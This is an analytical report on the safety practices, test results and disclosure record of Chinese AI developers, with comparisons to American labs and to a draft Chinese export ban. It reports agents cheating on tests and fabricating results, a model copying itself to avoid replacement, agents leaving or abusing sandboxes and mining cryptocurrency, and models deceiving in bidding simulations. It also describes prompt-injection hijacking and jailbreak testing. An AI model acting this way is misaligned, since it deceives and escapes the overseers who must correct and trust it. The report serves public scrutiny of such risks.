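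So a promise to stop is unreliable in either country, but the American companies still publish policies that people can compare with what they do. Critics could see that Anthropic had weakened its policy because the old version was public. Outsiders can't tell whether Alibaba or Moonshot has an internal policy, or whether either has weakened one.

In the United States, a California law passed in September 2025 requires large developers to publish a safety framework if they have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. The earlier estimate for Kimi K3's training run is about a sixth of that, so the law probably doesn't apply to most Chinese developers. The CAC could create a similar requirement in China by making companies include a framework in the self-assessment they already submit when they register a service.

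## What safety tests show and what the developers disclose

Chinese developers publish few safety results, so most of what outsiders know about their models' safety comes from governments, nonprofits, universities and journalists. Outside testers have generally found that Chinese models have weaker safeguards than the best American models, but also that Chinese models differ widely and some American models do just as badly.

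### Thirty-one results for 857 releases

In October 2026 SemiAnalysis published a review of 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. The nine are all the leading developers except Shanghai AI Laboratory. The Indian Express reports the review's main counts.

| Releases | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| With a safety result for that particular model | 31 | 3.6% |
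| With such a result at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| With no safety disclosure that the researchers could find | 813 | 94.9% |

That leaves 13 releases, which presumably came with some statement about safety but no result.

SemiAnalysis counted a disclosure only if it gave a figure or a substantive finding about a named model. The finding could concern harmful or toxic output, privacy, refusals, dangerous capabilities or resistance to jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. General claims that a company had tested a model or trained it to be safe did not count. For example, DeepSeek describes in a public document how it carries out safety evaluations and simulated attacks, according to the Arabic news site Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026), but this description doesn't show how any particular DeepSeek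 model did.

Disclosure is more common for flagship models than the 3.6 per cent figure suggests. SemiAnalysis counted 741 product models and 116 research models, and it did not apply a flagship's result to its other sizes and versions. Suppose a company releases a model in eight sizes, each as a base model and as an assistant, and publishes thorough tests of only the largest assistant. It has then disclosed results for one of 16 releases, or 6 per cent. Counting each version separately is reasonable because a smaller version may refuse harmful requests less reliably than the flagship. But companies divide their models into versions differently, so SemiAnalysis warned against using the percentages to rank the companies.

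The review gives no comparable figure for American developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports for some of their major models, but they also release smaller versions and updates, so they would probably score well below 100 per cent by the same method too. Comparing only flagship models would be more useful.

Two of the findings don't depend on how many small versions a company releases. One is that 22 of the 31 results came out only after the model was released. This matters most for open-weight models, because a developer can't take them back. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* gives the example of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator that was found after its release to be able to produce child sexual abuse material. Copies still circulate, although the original is no longer offered.

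SemiAnalysis also found that no major Chinese developer had released a leading text model with published tests for all three of hacking, biological risks and loss of control. Companies may have tested for all three privately, but anyone deciding whether to rely on Kimi K3 or Qwen3.8 has had to do so without seeing the results.

### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies on safety about twice a year. For the summer 2026 edition of its index, it collected evidence on nine companies from published material and a questionnaire, with a cutoff of 3 June. Seven experts, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Zeng Yi of Beijing's AI safety institute, graded the companies in six areas, and the institute averaged their grades. An A is worth 4 points and an F is worth 0.

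The table compares the three Chinese companies' grades in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) with those of Anthropic, which came first, and Elon Musk's xAI.

| Area | Z.ai | Alibaba Cloud | DeepSeek | Anthropic | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | F | F | F | C+ | D- |
| Current harms | C- | C- | D- | B- | F |
| Safety frameworks | D- | D- | F | B- | D |
| Existential safety | F | F | F | D+ | F |
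| Governance and accountability | F | D- | F | B | F |
| Information sharing | D | D | D- | B+ | D |
| Overall | D- (0.88) | D- (0.87) | F (0.47) | C+ (2.66) | F (0.65) |

The Chinese companies got their best grades for current harms, where Z.ai and Alibaba also beat Meta's D-. This area includes scores on public benchmarks for safety, which outsiders can run without a company's help. For risk assessment, which covers tests for dangerous capabilities and outside testing before release, the experts relied much more on what each company had disclosed. Some of the Chinese companies' low grades therefore probably reflect a lack of disclosure rather than poor practice. That explanation is weaker for Z.ai, which got an F for risk assessment even though it was the only one of the three to answer the questionnaire.

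Chinese law may have raised some grades. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), reviewers commended Chinese companies for practices the law required, such as labelling AI-generated content and reporting incidents. The summer edition attributes the three companies' ratings largely to the Chinese regulatory environment. It criticises their "complete passivity" in leaving the most severe risks to the government. Z.ai and Alibaba each got a D- for safety frameworks, although neither has published one.

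The three failing companies are American (xAI), Chinese (DeepSeek) and French (Mistral), so the institute concludes that poor safety is "a global problem, not a regional one". Average scores do differ by country, however. The five American companies average 1.78 points and the three Chinese ones 0.74, about one full grade lower. Nearly all of that difference comes from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The other two American companies, Meta and xAI, average 0.99, not far above the Chinese average.

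The index also leaves out Moonshot, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, MiniMax and StepFun, and its evidence predates GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3.

### GLM-5.2 in CAISI's safety tests

CAISI's July report on GLM-5.2 is one of the most detailed public accounts of a Chinese model's safeguards. The results were mixed and depended on whether the model was answering questions or carrying out tasks.

GLM-5.2 did best against hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an agent reads, such as an email, so that the agent works for the attacker instead of its user. CAISI gave the model simulated emails, calendars and documents, and measured how often an attacker could get it to carry out one of four malicious tasks. CAISI used a trial round to choose the most effective of 31 publicly known attacks for each model. None of the 31 worked on GLM-5.2. CAISI then used a program to search for new attacks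 for one of the four tasks. It took more attempts to hijack GLM-5.2 than the other open-weight models, but fewer than to hijack the closed American ones.

The hacking results were less reassuring. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 requests with an openly malicious purpose, and publicly known jailbreaks tended to make its answers less detailed. But when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved turning a software flaw into a working attack, with no malicious purpose stated, it never refused. Ten tasks are a small sample. A model that refuses a quarter of such tasks would still have about a 6 per cent chance of refusing none of the ten, though even that model would help with three out of four.

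Whether a model should refuse this work is debatable, because people who defend computer systems also write test attacks. A company that runs its model on its own servers can check who is asking and reserve such help for approved customers, but Z.ai can't do that for downloaded copies of GLM-5.2.

GLM-5.2 answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models CAISI tested, and in more detail, but fewer than the other Chinese models. CAISI didn't check whether the answers were correct, so the results don't show how much GLM-5.2 would help someone make a weapon.

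CAISI ran GLM-5.2 from its downloaded weights, without any filters that Z.ai might use on its own service, but tested the American models with their usual filters. The comparison is fair as a measure of what a malicious user can get, because that user can also download GLM-5.2, but it is unfair to Z.ai as a measure of how well it trains its models to refuse. CAISI treats its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2, because users can also remove the model's trained refusals.

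Z.ai had published no results of its own on hijacking, safeguards or hacking ability for CAISI to compare with.

### DeepSeek's safeguards

DeepSeek has done worse than Z.ai in most outside safety tests. In December 2025 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American nonprofit, found that DeepSeek V3.2 scored poorly in every area of its risk index except how often a model takes harmful actions in text-based games. CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter #67* ranks Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 as the safest models, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5.2. But GPT-5.2 also did badly in one important area, answering dangerous questions about viruses.

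Transformer wrote that DeepSeek's V3.2 was probably not capable enough to be dangerous, but objected that outsiders couldn't tell whether the company had tested it for safety at all. A developer that doesn't test its weaker models won't notice when a stronger one becomes dangerous.

According to Lingua Sinica, a DeepSeek technical paper gives an earlier model a jailbreak rate up to three times as high as those of comparable models from Alibaba, Anthropic and OpenAI. DeepSeek wrote that a "risk control system" had solved the problem. The China Media Project's five-minute jailbreaks cast doubt on this, since the testers used DeepSeek's own website, where the system was presumably running. The UK AI Security Institute has reported that some models take up to seven hours to jailbreak.

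The paper shows that DeepSeek had tested at least one model against its competitors and was willing to publish a bad result. It also shows why a test result needs checking after the developer announces a fix.

### Kimi K3 and the misconfigured sandbox

In August 2026 the American security company Frontier Security tested how well Kimi K3 could defend computer systems. It ran the model in a UK AI Security Institute sandbox that was meant to be cut off from the internet. Kimi K3 went online, found the solution to its task on the code-sharing site GitHub and used it.

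Colville explains that a mistake in the set-up had left a list of websites, including GitHub, open to Kimi K3. The model cheated on the test, but it didn't have to break through anything to do so. Engadget's *Chinese AI model Moonshot Kimi K3 also escaped its testing environment* and other reports exaggerated when they called this an escape. Kimi K3 also didn't attack anyone else's systems, unlike OpenAI's agents, which got out of a test environment earlier in the year and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

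The Chinese case is more worrying in one respect, because Frontier Security tested the version of Kimi K3 that anyone can use. Engadget points out that the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic involved unreleased models, or models whose safeguards the testers had deliberately lowered.

Yaron Singer, the company's founder, said that Kimi K3's lack of guardrails made it "a very good hacking model", according to The Straits Times' *China’s top AI model evaded testing environment, researchers say*. A lack of guardrails makes a model more likely to help a hacker, but not better at hacking. Looking up an answer on GitHub takes little skill, and Kimi K3 completed none of the attacks in the British and American testers' ExploitBench runs.

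Comparisons across many models also suggest that a developer's nationality is a poor guide to how its models behave. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the American AI security company Gray Swan, covers 17 benchmarks. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports some of the extremes. Attacks using hidden or malicious instructions succeeded 65 per cent of the time against Moonshot's later Kimi K3.1 Pro and 94 per cent of the time against a model from the American company Nvidia, compared with about 2 per cent for two of Google's newest models. Among American models, the rate of cheating on tasks ranged from 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 63 per cent for another Google model.

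### Concordia AI's risk monitor

Most of these tests assess one model at one point in time. Concordia AI built its risk monitoring platform to track changes over time, because developers' own assessments follow no common standard and other testers rarely repeat theirs. *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* describes the platform's first version, which covered models from 15 Chinese and foreign developers, and reports that hacking, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks had all risen sharply over the previous year.

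By May 2026, safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated, according to Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China. In August, the newsletter reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold as several models crossed a key threshold.

Risk can rise even as safeguards improve, if the models' abilities grow faster. Suppose a model's filters stop 90 per cent of dangerous requests instead of 80, but the answers that get through are four times as useful to an attacker. The attacker then gets twice as much help overall, even though half as many answers get through. Some of the August rise may also come from a change in method, since Concordia AI had launched a new version of the platform on 19 July.

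### Tests by Chinese institutions

CAICT, the state think tank behind the December 2024 safety promises, runs the most regular tests in China. In 2025, Jeffrey Ding followed up in ChinAI on three Chinese safety benchmarks that had launched with some publicity, and he later described CAICT's as the clear standout for regular updates.

In July 2025 CAICT released a safety assessment of 15 models that write code: nine from Alibaba's Qwen family, four from Z.ai and two from DeepSeek.

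| CAICT's rating | Number of models |
|---|---|
| Controllable risk | 1 |
| Low risk | 3 |
| Medium risk | 9 |
| High risk | 2 |

CAICT, a government-linked tester, put 11 of the 15 models in its two worst categories, which suggests that Chinese institutions are willing to criticize Chinese models. But according to ChinAI, CAICT keeps most of its results anonymous. A software company choosing between Qwen and GLM needs to know which two models were high-risk, and a developer has less reason to fix a fault that nobody will link to it.

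The same anonymity makes some of CAICT's other findings hard to use. CAICT reported that one Chinese reasoning model from 2025 produced harmful content three times as often when testers tried to elicit it. The model is fairly robust if the rate rose from 1 to 3 per cent, but almost unprotected if it rose from 20 to 60 per cent.

CAICT named DeepSeek-R1 in a joint test with Ant Group, the payments company. About 6 per cent of the model's written reasoning touched on sensitive categories, which CAICT called a new type of content risk. Developers that check only a model's final answers would miss this. Researchers at Peking University found that R1 could also get stuck in reasoning that never ended. This is more a problem of cost and reliability than of dangerous content, but someone could use it to tie up a company's chips.

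In February 2026 CAICT added deception, loss of control, dangerous misuse and agent safety to its benchmark. Its published results in 2025 covered only made-up facts and coding models. Concordia AI welcomed the expansion but noted that the tests CAICT announced for the first half of 2026 covered only some of the new subjects.

In CAICT's first results of 2026, agents that run on users' own devices seldom produced harmful text, but many did not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. Similarly, GLM-5.2 refused openly malicious questions but accepted every exploit-development task. The registration tests that Chinese law requires consist of questions and answers, so developers have had much more practice at making models answer acceptably than at making agents refuse harmful tasks.

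CAICT invites companies to register models for its tests and awards certificates afterwards, so a company may be able to enter a model it expects to do well. Chinese rules don't require developers of leading models to have people regularly attack the models to find weaknesses. In an interview that Ding summarises, the legal scholar Zhang Linghan says the system relies mainly on researchers' ethical conduct and on timely reports to the government.

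Shanghai AI Laboratory has also published a long assessment of about 20 Chinese and Western models. Its findings resembled those of Western researchers, according to Import AI, a newsletter on AI research. Chinese institutions evidently know how to run such tests.

### What the technical papers admit

Developers' own technical papers contain some of the frankest accounts of how Chinese models misbehave, mostly under the heading of reward hacking. A model hacks its reward when it finds a way to score well without doing what its developers wanted. In 2016, for example, OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game in which players earn points by hitting targets along the course. The program learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly, and outscored human players without finishing the race.

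Today's agents have many more ways to cheat. An agent given a programming problem may look for the answer online or interfere with the program that marks its work. In June 2026 Alibaba's Qwen team, quoted by Colville, called reward hacking, as such cheating is known, "an inevitable consequence of sustained optimisation towards an imperfect objective". If that is right, a developer that reports no reward hacking either hasn't looked for it or hasn't disclosed what it found.

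Colville went through the papers that Chinese developers published in 2026.

| Developer | What it has disclosed | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Agents reached GitHub after being denied access, tried to forge official instructions and brought down internal systems | – |
| Z.ai and Xiaomi | Agents used network access they already had to look for answers outside the test | – |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 sometimes crashed its training systems in early tests | Whether it tried to leave the sandbox for answers |
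| MiniMax | Models cheated in mathematical proofs and in training as realistic chatbots | Whether agents tried to leave the sandbox |

DeepSeek also said in September that it had tightened access controls after finding this behaviour. It has disclosed more than the others, which makes its agents look the worst behaved. In Frontier Security's test, Kimi K3 went straight to GitHub when it could, which suggests that Moonshot's silence reflects what it chose to disclose rather than how its agents behave.

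Alibaba compared its Qwen3.8 with rival models and reported that both Qwen3.8 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 tried to leave the sandbox to find answers. It found that GLM-5.3 tried most often. Alibaba competes with Z.ai, and it counted attempts without checking how many succeeded.

None of the papers describes an agent that broke through a properly secured sandbox or damaged an outside organisation's systems. Chinese agents may be less capable of this, or such incidents may have gone unnoticed or unpublished. Outsiders can't tell which from China's rules on cybersecurity incidents, which require companies to report serious incidents to the authorities but not to the public. American federal law doesn't guarantee public disclosure either, but when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the public heard about it from Hugging Face before OpenAI gave its own account. Colville thinks disclosure by the victim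 is less reliable in China, where victims also report to the authorities.

### Reuters' twenty studies

In a review of more than 200 research papers, technical reports and other documents, Reuters found at least 20 studies or evaluations since 2025 in which agents running on Chinese models deceived people, copied themselves or tested the limits placed on them. The Straits Times' *China's AI agents can lie and scheme* describes several.

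In a March 2026 experiment, researchers from Beihang University, Peking University and elsewhere had agents bid for contracts in a simulation. Each agent had information about what its product could do and what the customer wanted. The agents made at least one false claim in 88 per cent of sessions with Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Preview, 88 per cent with Moonshot's Kimi K2 and 84 per cent with DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. Deception rose by 12 to 20 percentage points once the agents could learn from earlier rounds. Because a 20-point rise from 84 or 88 per cent would exceed 100 per cent, the two sets of figures must measure different things or different rounds. Results for American models were similar.

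Another study, by Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, tested 11 agents with broken tools and missing files. Agents built on both Chinese and American models guessed, swapped in other sources or made up results and files instead of reporting failure. The researchers distinguish this from ordinary AI mistakes because the agents had information showing that the task had failed. This may matter more to a business than an agent escaping, since a false report of success is easy to miss.

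Researchers at Fudan University reported in March 2025 that a system built on an Alibaba model, without being told to, copied itself to another computing environment after finding information that it was about to be replaced. This was a controlled experiment, like most of the 20.

The case of ROME, an agent linked to Alibaba, was not staged. Its developers reported that it had connected to an outside machine without instructions and used some of Alibaba's computing power to mine cryptocurrency. Security systems detected and stopped the activity.

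Reuters searched for such cases, so its count of 20 doesn't measure how often Chinese agents misbehave. Many of the experiments were designed to provoke failures, and some of the people running the agents weren't Chinese. The review found no evidence that a Chinese agent had escaped to the wider internet on its own or evaded shutdown. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an American nonprofit, saw "the same warning signs US labs are seeing, in less capable systems". Mallen didn't think them especially dangerous yet, but expected misbehaviour to become harder to deal with as agents improve. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment cautioned that serious incidents in China might not be public.

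### Untested or unreported

Most Chinese developers publish safety test results so rarely that the absence of results for a model is only weak evidence that it was not tested. Suppose a developer tests half of its models and publishes one in five of those tests. If it has published no results for a particular model, there is still a 44 per cent chance that it tested that model, compared with 50 per cent across all its models. If it published nine tests out of ten, the chance would fall to 9 per cent.

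Registration requires tests for political and other restricted content, so it is mostly known whether developers have run them. ChinaTalk counts more than 6,000 approvals on the government's list, so the developers of those services have reported results to the regulator, though not to the public. No comparable requirement covers biological weapons or loss of control, so a company that publishes nothing about those risks may well not have tested for them.

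Some Chinese developers seem to be doing safety work that they haven't published. A researcher who trains agents at one developer told visitors that the team took some of its cues on safety from METR, an American group that tests AI agents, according to Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs*. The Cognitive Revolution reports that one big Chinese technology company has an agent write a daily report on American discussions of AI safety. These two accounts suggest interest in safety more than testing. Reuters also found that Alibaba, Z.ai and Xiaomi had begun setting up internal safety evaluation teams, according to the Arabic news site El Balad. If they were only beginning in the autumn of 2026, their earlier models may have had little specialised testing.

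A model's behaviour also offers some evidence of whether its developer runs safety tests it doesn't publish. GLM-5.2's strong resistance to hijacking was probably not accidental, so Z.ai may well have measured it without publishing the results. Tencent's and ByteDance's models refused harmful biology questions less often for a time, which suggests those companies may not have been testing for this.

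Dated records would be much better evidence. A developer could show an outside auditor its test plans, raw results and the decision to release, and let the auditor confirm publicly which risks the developer had tested for and when. Dangerous details could stay private. To rule out reports written afterwards, the developer could publish a digital fingerprint of the test report on the day it released the model. This is a short code calculated from the file, which would change if anyone altered a word of the report. If the auditor later found that the report matched the code, that would prove the report existed at launch, though the auditor would still have to judge whether the tests were any good.

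Former employees could also say whether tests took place, but the Future of Life Institute found no public whistleblowing policy at Z.ai, Alibaba or DeepSeek. The internet regulator could find out most easily. It could use the self-assessment to ask for the date and result of any test for hacking, biological weapons and loss of control, then publish a list of models for which a company reported no such tests.

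## How developers and Beijing have handled models that can hack

Between August and November 2026, Z.ai, Moonshot, Tencent and Alibaba each held something back when releasing a new model that could help hackers. These releases are the first real test of whether Chinese developers will restrain a dangerous ability. The test is hard because customers will pay for a model that finds and repairs software flaws, and much the same skill lets it attack software.

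### Z.ai's warning about GLM-5.3

When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, it said it would wait two weeks before publishing the weights because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. It planned to use the time to test the model and strengthen its safeguards, and it gave selected security partners access in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*.

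On the model's download page, *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai wrote that hacking ability had "developed faster than we expected". Z.ai must have expected some improvement, because it had trained the model to find flaws. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, suggests that the surprise was how quickly the model got better at turning flaws into working attacks. On ExploitGym, a set of 869 such tasks, GLM-5.3 completed 130 within the six-hour limit and GLM-5.2 completed 39.

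GLM-5.3 also beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known flaws, though all eight models in Z.ai's comparison scored between 77 and 85 per cent. By August many models could find flaws, but few were good at exploiting them. On ExploitBench, the Chrome test on which Kimi K3 had completed no attacks in July, scores ranged from 24 to 78 per cent, and GLM-5.3 got 54.

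Z.ai delayed only the release of GLM-5.3's weights, and subscribers could already use the model on the company's servers for $18 to $168 a month. Offering hosted access first was sensible, because Z.ai can watch for misuse and close accounts on its own servers. But it published the weights of a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, while it was still testing the full model.

Anthropic later gave Flash public information about two known flaws, one of them in Chrome, and the model combined the flaws into a working attack. This took eight hours of model time and 20 minutes of a researcher's time, and would have cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices, according to *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026). Such an attack works only against people who haven't installed the fixes, but many are slow to do so, which means that Flash, the version Z.ai didn't delay, was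 already useful to an attacker.

Z.ai presented the release as a benefit to defenders. It offered to scan open-source projects for flaws and opened a public website about those its models had already found. It reported more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious or critical. Some were in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. If none had been fixed yet, maintainers would have had to fix about 170 a day to finish before Z.ai released the weights.

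Colville reports that Z.ai has since taken the list down and now says on its website that it will publish future findings through state vulnerability databases. Z.ai had said that it listed only flaws that were already public, so removing them hid little from attackers. The change matters more for unrepaired flaws, because state agencies could learn of them before the software's maker does. Outsiders can also no longer follow Z.ai's work on its own site.

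Z.ai published the full model's weights before the end of August. It had acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the weights once they were public.

### What outside testers found

Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench in September. The model produced a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview. Two equally good models would typically differ by seven or eight successes over that many attempts by chance alone, so this test doesn't show that Mythos is better.

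In an internal Anthropic test, GLM-5.3 took full control of a program in four of 100 tasks, while GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 had done so in none. Working with a researcher, GLM-5.3 also found several unknown flaws in a browser over a day and combined them into an attack that let a malicious web page read files on a visitor's computer. The researcher spent less than an hour on the work. Anthropic reported the flaws to the browser's maintainer.

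GLM-5.3's safeguards proved easy to remove.

Anthropic has a commercial interest here. It competes with Z.ai and sells access to closed models. It also wants governments to test powerful models independently, which would inconvenience a company that publishes its weights quickly. But others reached similar conclusions. CAISI had already called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking, and Z.ai's own figure of 54 per cent on ExploitBench is close to the 57 per cent CAISI measured for Mythos Preview.

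The security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. The model completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, and refused none of the tasks. In a separate assessment, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios, though Reuters notes that the two tests were not identical. GLM-5.3 was therefore roughly as good as Mythos Preview at building single attacks, but probably well behind the best American models of the autumn at carrying out a whole operation.

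### Kimi K3.1 Pro, Hy4 and Qwen4-Max

Moonshot removed dangerous hacking material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and estimated that this lowered the model's hacking ability by 9.5 percentage points. The model still scored 81 on Moonshot's internal hacking test, up from 33 for its predecessor, Colville reports. Moonshot concluded that better programming data had also made the model better at hacking.

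If the 9.5 points refer to the same test, K3.1 Pro would have scored about 90 without the filtering. Moonshot would then have prevented about a sixth of the increase and released a model with the rest. Z.ai and Concordia AI had recommended this kind of filtering in a joint report in September. Moonshot's result suggests that filtering slows the growth of hacking ability but can't stop it while programming ability keeps improving.

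Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on 5 November. Artificial Analysis found that the model scored higher on its hacking tests than any other open-weight model, and that it refused no questions on safety grounds, whereas Alibaba's Qwen models sometimes did. Moonshot said Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored only three points higher on one important test. Moonshot argued that an open release would spread defensive tools more widely instead of "concentrating" them in a few companies' systems.

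Moonshot deserves credit for measuring the effect of its filtering and publishing a result that shows the method's limits. Xiaojian Li, who founded the safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing such material struck a good balance between cost and effectiveness but was not perfect. Someone with the weights can also train the model on the missing material, although this takes more skill and money than using prompts to get around its refusals.

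Tencent reduced the hacking functions of Hy4 before releasing it in early November. Its chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said that month that models' hacking ability, and soon their biological ability, would become great enough to do real harm. This is a clearer statement of concern than most Chinese developers have made. But without a comparison like Moonshot's, nobody outside Tencent can tell how much difference the reduction made.

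Alibaba did not release the weights of Qwen4-Max. Of the three measures, this gives the developer the most control, but safety explains it least well. Alibaba had already kept Qwen3.7 closed months before Beijing proposed any limits on hacking models, and a closed flagship brings in more money. Moonshot faces similar commercial pressure. Its technicians said in May that the researchers favoured open releases while the marketing team wanted the revenue from closed ones, according to The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all*.

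DeepSeek may also restrict some of its models' abilities. At the World Internet Conference in early November, one of its researchers said that openness could amplify AI's safety problems and that the company was exploring whether to do so.

### The draft export ban

On 16 October, before the last three of these releases, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to the country's export-control list. The draft would ban some exports and require a licence for others, according to Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*.

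| Subject | Banned from export | Licence required |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | AI that is very successful at writing and running malicious code, evading defences, escaping test environments or copying itself | AI that finds flaws in software |
| Models | Models trained on "core data", whose leak would gravely threaten politics, the economy or public order | The most advanced models, and those trained on less sensitive "important data" |
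| Agents | Leading agents for the military, core government work and critical infrastructure | Other leading agents |
| Hardware | – | Designs for AI chips; technology for clusters of over 10,000 AI chips |

A model counts as one of the most advanced if it has at least 2 trillion parameters, took at least 10^26 operations to train, or ranks in the world's top ten on any of several measures. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) found that four Chinese models, including Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max, met the parameter threshold, and that none had come near the compute threshold. The largest had used about 2 × 10^25 operations.

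These two thresholds are poor guides to danger. GLM-5.3, the model that caused the most alarm, has 753 billion parameters. The draft would cover it only because of its rankings or because officials judged it too good at hacking. The two hacking categories are also hard to separate, because one model can both find flaws and write the code that exploits them. If officials put a future GLM model in the banned category, Z.ai presumably could not publish its weights.

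If a model only needs a licence and the company is publishing it openly, the ministry promises to grant the licence automatically. A spokesperson said companies would report the model and export it immediately. No such procedure yet exists for technology, and Colville notes that an automatic licence for importing goods usually takes ten working days. The draft exempts anything already in the public domain, and companies could still sell foreigners access to a restricted model through an app or online service.

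The proposal was open for comment for a month and was still a draft in mid-November, but one part took effect immediately. Companies must register exports of the listed technologies, including deals already under way. ChinaTalk found no precedent for this in earlier revisions of the list.

The exemption for public technology gave companies a reason to publish before the rule became final. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro's weights during the comment period. The timing could be a coincidence, since Moonshot had also published K3 openly. But a final rule that keeps the exemption won't cover those weights, no matter how good the model is at hacking.

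### Safety or keeping technology at home

The Commerce Ministry gave safety as its first reason for the draft. Its spokesperson warned that terrorists or other malicious groups could use such AI to attack critical infrastructure and government systems, and said AI must stay under human control. The hacking items fit this explanation well, because a government worried only about foreign competition would have little reason to single out models that copy themselves or escape from test environments.

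Most of the other items fit it badly. The list includes chip designs, translation between languages spoken in China, solar panels and gene therapies. Ryan Etzcorn of the consultancy Ankura China Advisors pointed out in The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) that China has a growing advantage in these industries. One trigger for the interim registration is the transfer of a Chinese technology to foreign ownership. ChinaTalk connects this trigger with Manus, a Chinese agent startup that had moved to Singapore. Beijing had reversed the startup's sale to Meta.

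The exemptions also suggest that danger isn't the main criterion. A foreign hacker could still use a restricted model through its developer's website, although the developer could keep records and close the account. Countries that join the World AI Cooperation Organization, the Shanghai body that Beijing launched in July, would also get easier access to controlled technology, according to the Hong Kong news service etnet, though membership wouldn't make a model any less dangerous there.

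Keeping control of valuable technology therefore explains the list as a whole better than safety does. Even the ban on exporting hacking abilities may also be meant to keep a weapon for China's own use. Charles Li of TeamT5, a company that tracks cyberattacks in Asia, thinks Beijing increasingly sees these abilities as strategic assets.

Beijing may not separate safety from the aim of keeping technology at home. ChinaTalk quotes a 2020 speech in which Xi Jinping said that protecting intellectual property was a matter of national security. Inside China, rules written for safety would require tests before a company gave a powerful hacking model to Chinese customers, while rules written to keep technology at home could omit those tests. The export draft covers only what leaves the country.

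Few specialists expect it to end open releases. The newsletter AI Safety in China called it "not the end of open weight", and Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, argues that Beijing is showing it could stop open releases but isn't doing so now. Beijing has good reasons to allow them, because open models attract goodwill and cloud customers and undercut expensive American services, as Tech Policy Press explains. The Jamestown Foundation thinks Beijing may instead introduce "tiered governance", with rules that depend on a model's risk.

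### The dispute over open weights

Supporters of open weights say that defenders need them. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, safeguards stopped leading American models from helping with the investigation, so Hugging Face used GLM-5.2.

Their opponents reply that a company can give defenders a powerful model without giving it to everyone. Anthropic let trusted partners use Mythos Preview, and they found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. But a small firm may not have such access when it is attacked. The Hugging Face case is a good argument for admitting defenders to such programmes much faster, and it supports full publication only if faster admission proves impossible.

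Open weights also allow outside scrutiny and give users a model that no company can change or withdraw. Some safety research, including work by the British government's testers, needs direct access to the weights, according to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. But scrutiny after release comes too late to fix the copies people already have. Anthropic, CAISI and Irregular all reported on GLM-5.3 after Z.ai had released it. Giving the weights privately to a few testers first would have provided much of the same scrutiny while Z.ai could still act on the results.

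The argument against publishing weights is that a developer can't recall them, watch how people use them or improve the safeguards on every copy. On 17 August OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, linked to GLM-5.3's launch page and warned that open-weight models close to the best at hacking would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI sells closed models, so Brockman's warning is as self-interested as Anthropic's.

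One reply is that closed models are dangerous too. The agents that attacked Hugging Face weeks before Brockman's warning ran on OpenAI's own models. Keeping weights private doesn't prevent accidents, but OpenAI could at least stop those agents and change the models. Nobody can do that for a copy of GLM-5.3 on someone else's computer. DeepLearning.AI suggested another reply, that the alarm might exceed the threat, and cited Kimi K3's failures on ExploitBench. That was reasonable when the article came out, but Anthropic's results for GLM-5.3 made it outdated within weeks.

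Moonshot has the best answer so far to the problem of users removing safeguards, which is to leave dangerous knowledge out of the model, but K3.1 Pro's score shows how incomplete this approach is.

Reports of real attacks don't settle the dispute. In October the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries. In August researchers at the firm Dream found that an automated attack on Taiwan's government had used open-source agents. Both cases show that attackers use these tools, but not how much damage they would have done without them. The hackers CrowdStrike described may not have needed DeepSeek's weights, since DeepSeek also sells cheap access to its models online.

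Timing may matter more than any of these arguments. Anthropic's partners had more than four months to repair software between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the publication of GLM-5.3's weights. Z.ai's decision to wait accounted for two weeks of that head start, and the rest existed because Z.ai was behind. If Chinese developers catch up, defenders will get a head start only if someone deliberately gives them one, and two weeks would be far too little.

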